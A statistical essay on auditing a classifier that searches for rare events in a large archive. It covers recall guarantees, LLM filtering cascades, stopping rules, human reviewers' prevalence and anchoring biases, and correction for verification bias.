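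The bound holds at any sample size, even if people look at the stake after every label. BARGAIN uses this to check items gradually. It starts with a high threshold and draws items above it until the test succeeds, then moves to a lower threshold and repeats the test. When the budget runs out, it returns the last threshold that passed. It checks no items far below the final threshold.

Recall is harder, because only labelled events show what share of events lies above a threshold. Zeighami and colleagues prove that the difficulty is not specific to their method. Consider any method that never draws low-scoring items more often than high-scoring ones and guarantees a recall target of at least 50% on every possible data set of a given size and number of events. With *k* checks, a prevalence of *q* and a permitted failure rate of δ, its precision will be no higher than the prevalence in at least

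(1 − *q*)^*k* − δ

of runs. For the archive, with 400 checks and a permitted failure rate of 10%, this comes to 35% of runs. In those runs the returned set is no better than a random selection. The reason is that all the events might be at the very bottom of the ranking. A sample that happens to include nothing from there can't rule this out, so a method with a strict guarantee has to return nearly everything.

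BARGAIN therefore offers a relaxed version, which guarantees recall only in the part of the ranking where events are reasonably dense. The experiments set the minimum density at 2%. This table shows the precision of the returned sets on the three data sets with the rarest events, for a recall target of 90%.

| Target of the search | Prevalence | SUPG | BARGAIN, strict | BARGAIN, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
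| Hummingbirds in photographs | 0.1% | 90.3% | 0.1% | 97.8% |
| City relations in text | 2.5% | 13.2% (missed its recall target) | 2.5% | 28.0% |
| Employee relations in text | 2.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 22.0% |

The strict version's precision equals the prevalence, as the proof implies. The relaxed version beats SUPG on all three and meets the recall target on each. But it could do badly in the archive, because only 1% of the 4,000 items after the top 1,000 contain an event, which is below the 2% minimum. The guarantee would then cover 90% of the 150 events in the top 1,000, or 67.5% of all events.

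### What the 2026 comparisons add

Later studies have compared these methods on semantic filtering, in which a language model decides whether each document in a collection meets a condition written in plain language. In systems called cascades, a small model scores all the documents and a larger, more expensive one decides the uncertain cases. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, tested four cascades on ten collections, with a target of 95% accuracy and a 5% chance of failure. They ran three of the cascades 100 times on each collection.

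LOTUS, which uses SUPG's sampling and large-sample bounds, met the target in 98.2% of runs and settled 83% of documents without the larger model. BARGAIN met it in 98.8% of runs but settled only 49% of documents without the larger model. ScaleDoc, which trains a small neural network for each query, met it in 85% of runs and settled 51%. The fourth system, Task Cascade, was run once on each of ten collections. It met the target on eight, but building its cascade cost more than sending every document to the larger model would have.

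On these figures, the finite-sample guarantee added little reliability and greatly reduced the savings. Part of BARGAIN's deficit may come from the benchmark, which forced its two thresholds to be symmetric. The pattern of LOTUS's failures also partly supports the objection to SUPG. LOTUS missed the target 13 times in 100 on legal contracts and five times on film scripts, but never on the other eight collections. Hou and colleagues point out that the contracts and scripts are long and hard to judge, but these are also the two smallest collections. Each system could label 10% of the documents, which was about 49 contracts and 100 scripts, compared with around 1,000 or more in each of the other collections.

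Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, argue that existing safety margins are too large because they cover score ranges with plenty of labels as well as those with few. Their method adds a margin only where labels are sparse. It also uses a better classifier and a first stage that settles easy queries by clustering. With all three changes, it ran 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the best earlier method and met a 90% accuracy target on 95% of queries.

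Little of this applies directly to rare events, because both studies use accuracy as the target, and a system that finds nothing can meet such a target when events are rare. Hou and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they varied prevalence in two collections. At 10%, the lowest prevalence they tried, the systems' F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) differed by more than 20 points, although the accuracy of LOTUS and BARGAIN hardly changed with prevalence.

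In many of these experiments, the true labels also come from a language model. For the four text collections that Zeighami and colleagues added, GPT-4o supplied the labels and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini supplied the scores. Hou and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, also treat a larger model's answers as the truth. The guarantee then covers only agreement with the larger model. If that model misses a kind of event, the cascade can meet its target and still miss every event of that kind. Human labels also contain errors and cost far more, so a project that relies on them may have to use small samples, where the large-sample methods are weakest.

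### Why a run of negatives is not enough

Lawyers and medical researchers faced the same stopping problem before language models were in use. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find every relevant document among a company's emails, and in a systematic review, researchers try to find every published study on a question. Both groups use technology-assisted review, in which people read documents in the order a classifier ranks them and the classifier keeps learning from their decisions.

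Stopping after a long run of event-free items can miss many events, and the right length for the run depends on how thinly the remaining events are spread, which nobody knows. Suppose 40 events are scattered at random among the 4,000 items after the top 1,000, and people reading the archive stop after 200 event-free items in a row. Any particular 200 of those items have about a 13% chance of containing no event, but a new run can begin after every event, so there are many chances for one to reach 200. On average, people would stop about 650 items into the 4,000, with recall at only 78%. Waiting for 500 event-free items would be safer, but people would still stop before the end of the 4,000 about one time in five.

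A run of negatives is also evidence only about items with similar classifier scores. If the classifier ranks a whole type of event near the bottom, people checking from the top will see the same run of negatives whether there are five such events or 500.

More careful rules fit a statistical model to the pattern of relevant documents found. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes one that estimates the total number of relevant documents and adjusts for the uncertainty of its recall estimate. Of the rules tested, this rule had the smallest mean squared error in recall at the stopping point. It may well be the best choice on average, but it doesn't guarantee the recall of a single review, because the model has to extrapolate to documents nobody has read.

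### Testing the unread items

People can avoid this extrapolation by checking a random sample of the unread items. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed such a test in 2020 for systematic reviews. The test assumes that recall is still below the target and calculates how many events must then remain. People can stop if the sample contains so few events that the result would be unlikely under that assumption.

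Suppose people have read the top 5,000 items, found 190 events, and want to show that recall is at least 90%. If it were lower, the archive would contain at least 212 events, so at least 22 would remain among the 95,000 unread items. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, gives the chance of finding none of *K* remaining events in a sample of *n* from *N* items as approximately

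(1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*

With *K* = 22, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 12,100. If people check that many items and find nothing, they can claim 90% recall with 95% confidence. The next table gives the sample size needed for different targets and the chance of finding no events in each sample, given that 10 actually remain.

| Recall to be shown | Events that would remain if recall were lower | Random checks needed, if none finds an event | Chance of finding none |
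|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 or more | 5,700 | 54% |
| 90% | 22 or more | 12,100 | 26% |
| 95% | 11 or more | 22,600 | 7% |

It takes more checks to show even 80% recall than it took to find 95% of the events. A sample that contains an event can still pass the test, but it has to be larger.

The 5% chance of error applies to a single test at a stopping point chosen in advance. If people test after every batch and stop the first time they pass, they have many chances to pass by luck, so the overall chance of error is higher than 5%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) also object in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this rule is among those that change which documents people read, and that most legal reviews use commercial software that doesn't allow such changes.

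### Certifying recall with a sample drawn beforehand

Lewis and colleagues start from a stopping rule that is common in practice. Before the review, people label each document in a random sample of the collection as relevant or not. They then read down the ranking and stop once they have come across, say, 80% of the relevant documents in the sample.

If people stop checking once they have found 80% of the sampled events, recall falls short of 80% on average. Suppose the sample contains ten events. Their positions in the order of discovery divide the full sequence of events into eleven parts, which are equal on average. People therefore find the eighth sampled event, on average, when they have found 8/11 of all events, or 73%. The bias arises because they check the estimate repeatedly and stop the first time it reaches 80%. It shrinks as the sample grows, but samples of rare events are small.

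The paper treats the stopping point as a quantile, the position in the reading order by which people have found 80% of the events. With ten sampled events, a standard formula places this position one fifth of the way from the eighth to the ninth, so people have to keep reading until they find the ninth. In the paper's example, the eighth and ninth sampled events are the 18,307th and 22,151st documents read, which gives an estimate of 19,076. The true position is 19,072.

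Such close agreement is partly luck with only ten events, so Lewis and colleagues also give a rule with a confidence level. If people have found less than 80% of all events, each sampled event has a less than 80% chance of being among them. The binomial distribution then gives the number of sampled events people must find to make luck an unlikely explanation. With ten, even finding all of them isn't enough for 95% confidence, because 0.8 to the tenth power is 11%. The smallest sample that works is fourteen events, and people must find all of them. In a sample of 50, they must find 45.

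Lewis and colleagues conclude that, in almost all the cases they studied, the random sample should be larger than the minimum, even though random checks find so few events. A small sample forces people to read much further than the target requires. The figures below roughly illustrate this effect for the archive. They are for showing 80% recall with 95% confidence, and assume that events are spread evenly within each part of the ranking.

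| Events in the sample | Random checks beforehand | Sampled events to find | Average reading down the ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7,000 | 14 | 31,400 | 38,400 |
| 30 | 15,000 | 28 | 9,500 | 24,500 |
| 50 | 25,000 | 45 | 4,300 | 29,300 |

With fourteen sampled events, there is about an even chance that at least one lies in the bottom 95,000 items, in which case people must read until they reach it. With a larger sample, they can stop without finding the few hardest events. Of the three options, the one that takes the least work still takes about five times as much as reading the top 5,000 items. Reading only those items finds 95% of the events but gives no proof of recall.

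Whether the proof justifies that much checking depends on who needs it. Lewis and colleagues report that courts have sanctioned parties for missing the retrieval targets they had promised to meet. They also report that the US Justice Department's antitrust division has a model agreement that covers only reviews that finish training the classifier before the main reading begins. They attribute this to the lack of valid stopping rules for reviews in which training and reading happen together. A project that only wants examples of an event has much less reason to do the checking that certification requires.

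### Stopping when another event is not worth its cost

Two papers question whether recall should be the target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) argues that a recall target gives every relevant document equal value, although a few large, well-conducted studies often decide the result of a review. Its rule stops screening when the evidence is sufficient for the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) adds that rules with certified recall do not account for the cost of reaching it, and proposes weighing the cost of further screening against its benefit to the decision. Liskowski and Schmaus make a similar change in one of their two database algorithms. Users may not know which targets are achievable on their data, so with this algorithm they set only the weights given to errors and to the cost of checking.

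For the archive, the simplest approach is to decide how many checks it is worth making to find one more event. If the answer is 50, the project should stop after the top 1,000 items, because each event in the next part takes 100 checks to find. If the answer is 1,000, it should stop after 5,000 items. People can estimate the current number of checks per event from their recent finds without knowing recall, although the estimate is rough when those finds are few.

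This works best when each additional event is much like the others. In a systematic review, a small study found late usually adds little to the many already included. But a low-scoring event may belong to a family that nobody has found yet, which could make it much more valuable to the project than another example from the top of the ranking.

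## How people err when they verify proposals

The stopping rules and recall guarantees above assume that the person's verdict is correct. If someone mistakenly rejects a real event, every later calculation counts that item as event-free. A second reader would usually catch occasional slips, but most readers share some errors. People miss a larger share of events when events are rare, and they tend to agree with a label that software has suggested.

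### Missing events because they are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested the effect of rarity with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. When the share of displays containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

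Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, which is close to the archive's prevalence of 0.2%. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers were hardly more common than usual. Six radiologists later read the 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers during normal work than in the later reading.

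A reviewer who sees plenty of common events may still overlook a rare kind. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage for illegal items. Of the 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found only 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

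Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or demand stronger evidence before they say yes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people corrected many of their misses when they could change their previous answer, so some had probably seen the target and pressed "no" out of habit. The effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

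All these experiments used images. People reading text could also skim or lose concentration, but text labels often involve vaguer categories, which rarity can affect differently. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compares the prevalence effect with a tendency to broaden a category as clear examples of it become scarce. Broadening the category would lead reviewers to report more false events, whereas the prevalence effect would lead them to miss more real ones.

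### A field experiment on a labelling platform

Taking a majority vote among several people, a common safeguard, can increase the share of rare events missed, as Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into blasts, which are cancerous, and other cells. When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, and the students knew this, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

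If each person independently misses a share *m* of the events, a majority of three misses

*m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 30%, this comes to 22%, so voting helps. When *m* is 60%, it comes to 65%, so the majority is more likely to be wrong than any one person.

The team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests for prize money. Two thirds of the images each person saw were unlabelled, and 20% of these showed blasts in every condition. The other third had known answers, which people saw after responding. The researchers varied the share of blasts among these feedback images (20% or 50%) and the form of the answer (yes or no, or a probability on a slider). Each person took part in one of the four combinations. Balanced feedback raised the overall share of blasts a person saw only from 20% to 30%.

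With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. Asking for probabilities made little difference to individual misses, but it helped when the team combined nine answers per image. A person who gives a blast a 40% chance still raises the average, whereas a "no" counts fully against it.

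Even the averaged probabilities were too low. The team corrected them by recalibration, using a formula that converts a stated probability *p* into a corrected one, *f*:

ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + β

The feedback images, whose answers are known, determine α and β. A positive β raises every probability, and α controls how far the corrected values spread out. With invented values of 1 for α and 1.7 for β, an average of 35% becomes 75% and counts as a blast, while 10% becomes 38% and still doesn't.

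The team tried this on each person's answers separately and then on the combined answers as well. These are the miss rates with 20% blasts in the feedback:

| Labels | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One person, yes or no, or a probability | about 35–40% |
| One person, recalibrated | 58% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually | about 55% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and then as a group | about 9% |

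The last method raised false alarms on only about 3% of the other cells. Recalibrating individuals alone made things worse, probably because each person had seen too few feedback images. Someone who completed the minimum of 200 images saw about 67 with known answers, about 13 of them blasts. Epping and colleagues did not test group recalibration without the individual step, so it isn't clear whether that step contributed anything.

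The labellers' errors also carried over to the classifiers the team trained on their labels. The yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts, and the classifier trained on them missed 24%.

The experiment shows that feedback and recalibration can help, but not how well they work for truly rare events, because its prevalence of 20% is a hundred times that of the archive. Both methods also need events that have already been identified. The feedback images included 116 different blasts, while the whole archive contains only 200 events, and the project has to find those before it can use them.

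### Different conditions for flagged and unflagged items

In the archive, 15% of the items the classifier flags contain an event, compared with 0.2% of all items. The prevalence effect should therefore be weaker for someone checking flagged items than for someone reading the archive at random. It may not disappear, since labellers on DiagnosUs missed more than a third of blasts at 20% prevalence, though that miss rate won't carry over to other reviewers and easier events.

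The effect should remain at full strength, or be even stronger, among unflagged items. Only about 0.05% of them contain an event, well below the 0.15% cut-off for ultra-rare items in the luggage game. A reviewer who knows the classifier did not flag these items has even less reason to expect an event. The remaining events may also look different from the ones the reviewer has been confirming.

One easy precaution is to shuffle the audit sample of unflagged items with the flagged ones and not tell reviewers which are which. If they check 1,000 of each, about 7.5% of the items will contain an event. This should make reviewers more alert to events among the unflagged items, but it also halves the share of events they see compared with checking only flagged items. If the missed events belong to an unfamiliar family, that family will still be extremely rare in the mixture.

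### Agreeing with the suggested label

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, annotators applied 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", to 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, with five people labelling each quote. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the interface.

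Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, they applied 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Telling annotators that the labels came from AI did little to prevent the increase. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 raised the overlap less, to 65%.

GPT-4's text suggestions would have changed the results of a study that used the labels. Annotators in the control group found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while those who saw the suggestions found 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear far more accurate. Its average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels it had influenced.

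The labels were open to interpretation, so some suggestions may have improved on what people would have chosen alone. The experiment can't determine whether they did, but it shows that the reviewed labels were no longer an independent test of the model. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident but did no better on simple comprehension checks.

A model's suggestions can anchor experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview without suggestions and another with suggestions from GPT-4. Their average agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. One expert went from 29.0% to 84.4%, and another only from 59.6% to 62.2%. The size of the average increase is uncertain because there were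 only four experts and each worked on different interviews with and without suggestions, but agreement rose for all four.

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, found less reason for concern. Two annotators checked a language model's labels for 24 emotional qualities and tones in 40 short Polish texts. They agreed with each other and with the model 70–80% of the time. When they later labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the answers. Langner and colleagues give no figure for the decrease, and both annotators had already seen how the model labelled similar texts. Schroeder and colleagues' much larger experiment, with a separate control group, is better evidence about anchoring. But anchoring might be weaker for an event defined more sharply than "mistrust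 or skepticism".

Anchoring affects flagged and unflagged items differently. A flag suggests that an item contains an event, which encourages reviewers to confirm false alarms. If they wrongly confirmed 10% of the 850 false alarms, they would report 235 events instead of 150, and precision would appear to be 23.5% instead of 15%. The prevalence effect makes reviewers more likely to reject flagged items, so the two errors partly offset each other. The absence of a flag suggests that there is no event, so anchoring and rarity both make reviewers more likely to miss events in unflagged items.

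### What agreement between annotators can show

Projects often check label quality by having two people label the same items. The percentage of items on which they agree is a poor measure when events are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 items and each report ten events, but only five of these events are the same. They agree on 990 items, or 99%, even though each rejected half of the events the other reported.

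Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 10 of 1,000 items positive, and 5 of those items are the same. They agree on 99% of all items, but they would be expected to agree on 98.02% if each marked 1% at random, so kappa is only 0.49. Positive specific agreement, which Langner and colleagues report, ignores the items that both people reject. It is twice the number of items both mark positive, divided by the total number of positive marks. Here it is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%.

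Neither measure reveals an event that both reviewers missed. Both can also rise simply because reviewers see the same suggestions. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators applied rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels. Agreement is a useful measure of how clear the definition is only when reviewers work independently and without suggestions.

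### Remedies and what they cost

Blind review prevents the classifier's proposal from influencing the annotator's judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Duolingo used to relabel short texts in eleven languages. The main annotators judged the texts before anyone considered the model's answers, an order the team chose because of the anchoring studies. A senior expert then checked a random sample of texts, plus selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed. If the evidence remained unclear, the expert kept the annotator's label.

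Estimates of how much longer annotation takes without suggestions vary widely. Choi and colleagues' experts took more than twice as long without them, reading 96 words a minute instead of 225. In Langner and colleagues' study, it took about one and a half times as long. But Schroeder and colleagues' control group, which had no suggestions, was faster, at 54 seconds per quote compared with 66–79 seconds for the groups with GPT-4's suggestions. Those groups also had to answer an extra question rating the suggestions, which may explain part of the difference.

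Blind review takes the most time when the items are long. If reviewers can't see where in a ten-minute recording the classifier detected a call, they have to listen to all ten minutes. A compromise is to give them short clips, some flagged by the classifier and some chosen at random, without saying which are which.

Another option is to show the classifier's suggestion only after the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. The reviewer can then correct a slip, and the project can use the first answer to measure agreement and the revised one in the data set. The reviewer has to look again at each item where their judgement differs from the suggestion. This does little to catch missed events in the audit, however, because the classifier's suggestion for every unflagged item is "no event". A reviewer who misses an event will see a matching suggestion and have no reason to look again, and one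 who finds an event may change a correct answer after seeing the suggestion.

Projects can also plant items with known answers. Airports in many countries do this by projecting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students searching for a T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In one experiment, the students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them. The planted targets seem to work mainly by making targets feel more common, which directs people's eyes towards similar shapes. Telling people the answer afterwards helped but was not essential.

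The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that Becker and colleagues planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, people became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. This is a serious limitation in an audit, which is meant to find the events the classifier misses, because most events available for planting are ones it already finds. Planting may also cause more false alarms, although they stayed very rare in the letter searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier study, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms.

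Planted items can also measure how often reviewers miss events. Adding 50 known events to an audit of 1,000 unflagged items adds 5% to the reading. If reviewers find 45 of them, their estimated miss rate is 10%, though with only 50 planted events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. Their miss rate may be higher for events the classifier missed, if those are harder to recognise than the planted ones.

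In double labelling, two people judge each item independently and a third adjudicates when they disagree, which roughly doubles the work. If each misses 10% of events and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But if 5% of events are so hard that everyone misses them, the two together miss at least 5%. Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on how much a second reader helps with rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so the second reader may still be worth the extra work. The adjudicator should see every item that either reader marked positive, because a majority rule can discard events that only one reader noticed.

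### How reviewers' errors change the recall estimate

Suppose reviewers correctly confirm all 150 flagged events but miss a share *m* of the events in the audit. When the project scales up the audit to all 99,000 unflagged items, it will on average estimate 50 × (1 − *m*) missed events instead of 50. Its estimate of recall becomes

150 ÷ (150 + 50 × (1 − *m*))

The true recall is 75% in every row of this table.

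| Share of events reviewers miss in the audit | Estimated missed events | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 75.0% |
| 10% | 45 | 76.9% |
| 30% | 35 | 81.1% |
| 50% | 25 | 85.7% |
| 73%, as in the luggage game | 13.5 | 91.7% |

A 10% miss rate barely changes the recall estimate. If reviewers also missed 10% of the flagged events, they would confirm 135 and the estimate would return to 75%, although the estimated total would fall from 200 events to 180. The project therefore overestimates recall when reviewers miss a larger share of events among unflagged items than among flagged ones, which the prevalence effect makes likely. If planted items give a believable value for *m*, the project can correct the count by dividing by 1 − *m*, which turns 45 back into 50.

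False alarms by reviewers can do much more damage. If reviewers wrongly report an event in one of every 1,000 event-free audit items, scaling up the audit adds about 99 nonexistent events to the estimate of missed events. Estimated recall then falls from 75% to about 50%, even if the reviewers miss nothing. An audit of 1,000 unflagged items should produce only one or two reported events at these rates, so a second person can check them all with little extra work.

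## Estimating how many events the classifier missed

Suppose people check all 1,000 flagged items in the archive and a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged ones. They confirm 150 events among the flagged items and find one among the unflagged. Because they checked only one in 99 unflagged items, the missed event they found represents about 99 such events. Estimated recall is therefore 150 out of 249, or 60%. Using 150 out of 151 would give a recall of 99%, but that leaves out events among the unchecked items. The 60% estimate is calculated correctly, but it is still 15 percentage points below the true recall of 75% because 1,000 checks are few for events this rare.

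### Verification bias

Medical researchers call the error in the first calculation verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely than others to have the definitive examination, and researchers compute recall (called sensitivity in medicine) from the examined people alone. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, 75 of whom have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

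Counting only the patients who had a biopsy overstates the scan's sensitivity and understates its specificity. Among those patients, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 35 out of 60, or 58%. After correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%, so the scan misses many cancers but raises few false alarms.

Published studies have often made this mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies. The size of the error varies. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a breast cancer test, correcting for the bias lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% and barely changed specificity. Annotation projects can expect a larger error, because they usually check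 nearly all the flagged items but only a tiny share of the rest.

### The correction and its assumption

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the checked items to estimate how many events there are among the unchecked ones, separately for positive and negative test results. In the terms of an annotation project:

corrected recall = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

*A* is the number of flagged items multiplied by the share of checked flagged items that contain an event. *B* is the same product for the unflagged items. In the cancer example, *A* is 100 × 50/75, or about 67, and *B* is 400 × 5/40, or 50. Sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to apply the method to three screening tests at once.

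The correction assumes that, among items with the same classifier result, whether someone checked an item is unrelated to whether it contains the event. Statisticians call such unchecked labels "missing at random". The assumption fails if, for instance, people check unflagged items that someone has complained about. If 4 of 1,000 such items contain an event, about eight times the rate among unflagged items in general, the correction gives an estimate of 396 missed events and a recall of 27%, which is too low. If people instead pick short, simple items that rarely contain the event, the recall estimate will be too high.

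Cronin and Vickers mention a method that also takes account of other reasons for checking, but it can only use reasons that somebody recorded. Drawing the unflagged items at random avoids the problem, because chance alone then decides which ones people check. (It does nothing about reviewers who look at an event and fail to see it.)

### When the audit finds nothing

Random drawing makes the correction valid, but the result can still be far from the truth. An audit of 1,000 random unflagged items can turn out in only a few ways:

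| Events found in the audit | Chance | Estimated missed events | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 99 | 60% |
| 2 | 8% | 198 | 43% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 297 or more | 34% or less |

None of these estimates is close to 75%, and the most likely one is 100%. Over many audits, the estimated number of missed events averages 50, which is correct, but estimated recall averages 82%, which is too high. The first missed event that people find lowers estimated recall by 40 percentage points and the second by only 17, so the low estimates don't fully offset the high ones.

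Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found the same upward bias for a document search with a true recall of 25%. The search returned 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and missed 3,000 relevant ones among the 100,000 it did not return. With random samples of 100 from each group, estimated recall averaged 31%. Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search by this estimate have a perverse incentive to use a smaller sample, because it is less likely to contain a missed document. In the archive, an audit of only 100 unflagged items would find no missed events 95% of the time, and the archive's owners could then report perfect recall.

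A clean audit is still evidence, and a simple calculation gives its strength. If a share *p* of the unflagged items contain an event, the chance that *n* random ones include none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*np*)

If a share *p* of the items the classifier rejected are events, the chance that *n* random checks of those items find no events falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* checks find no events, we can say with 95% confidence that the share is no higher than 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

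If 1,000 checks of unflagged items find no events, the upper limit is 0.3% of the unflagged items, or 297 missed events. Recall could be as low as 150 out of 447, which is 34%. The audit rules out a recall of 20%, but the classifier could still be missing anywhere from none to two thirds of the events.

To establish 90% recall, people would have to show that the classifier missed no more than about 17 events, which takes about 17,800 checks that find no events. (The rule slightly overstates the number when the audit covers a large part of the archive, and an exact calculation gives about 16,000.) Here, with 50 missed events, 17,800 checks would find about nine, giving an estimate near the truth and a 95% interval for recall of roughly 61% to 87%. That is a useful result, but it requires almost eighteen times as much reading as checking all the flagged items.

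The number of missed events that people find, not the total number of checks, limits the precision of the estimate. Cronin and Vickers show this with two published studies. One tested 435 women for a virus linked to cervical cancer, gave 122 of them the definitive examination and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The examinations had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. The other studied heart disease in 14,273 patients, and its examinations found 32 missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

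### Sampling by score

The classifier's scores can make an audit more productive. Of the 50 missed events in the archive, 40 are among the 4,000 items just below the threshold and only 10 are among the other 95,000. Auditors can divide the unflagged items into bands of similar scores, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each.

Within a stratum, the share of events in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole stratum. Multiplying it by the size of the stratum gives the estimated number of events there, and adding up the strata gives the total:

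missed events = sum over the strata of *N* × *r* ÷ *n*

*N* is the number of items in the stratum, *n* the number that people check and *r* the number of events they find. The Begg–Greenes correction is the simplest case, with all the unflagged items in one stratum. Recall has to be calculated by adding up the events across strata before dividing. Averaging it over the strata makes no sense, because it is 100% in every flagged stratum and zero in every unflagged one.

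Here is what a typical audit of 1,000 unflagged items might find if people take 400 from the next 4,000 and 600 from the rest:

| Stratum | Items | Checked | Events found | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Next | 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 40 |
| Rest | 95,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 150 out of 190, or 79%, which is close to the true value. Over many audits, this design reduces the standard error of the estimated number of missed events to about 44, compared with 70 when 1,000 items are drawn at random from all the unflagged ones. A simple random audit would need about two and a half times as many checks to match this.

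The lower limit on recall does not improve, however. If 600 checks in the last stratum find no events, the rule of three still allows an event rate of up to 0.5%, or 475 events among its 95,000 items. Even if the estimate of 40 events in the middle stratum is exactly right, recall could be as low as 150 out of 665, or 23%. This is worse than the 34% from a simple audit that finds no events, because the last stratum, which determines the limit, received fewer checks. The classifier's scores can't raise the limit unless we assume that low-scoring items rarely contain events, which the audit is supposed to test.

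A common formula for the margin of error hides this. Each stratum adds *N*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* to the variance of the total, where *p* is its true share of events. Because *p* is unknown, people use the share in the sample. That share is zero in the last stratum, so the formula adds no variance for its 95,000 items. For the audit in the table, this gives an interval for recall of about 66% to 99%, even though roughly four fifths of the true variance comes from the ten events in the last stratum.

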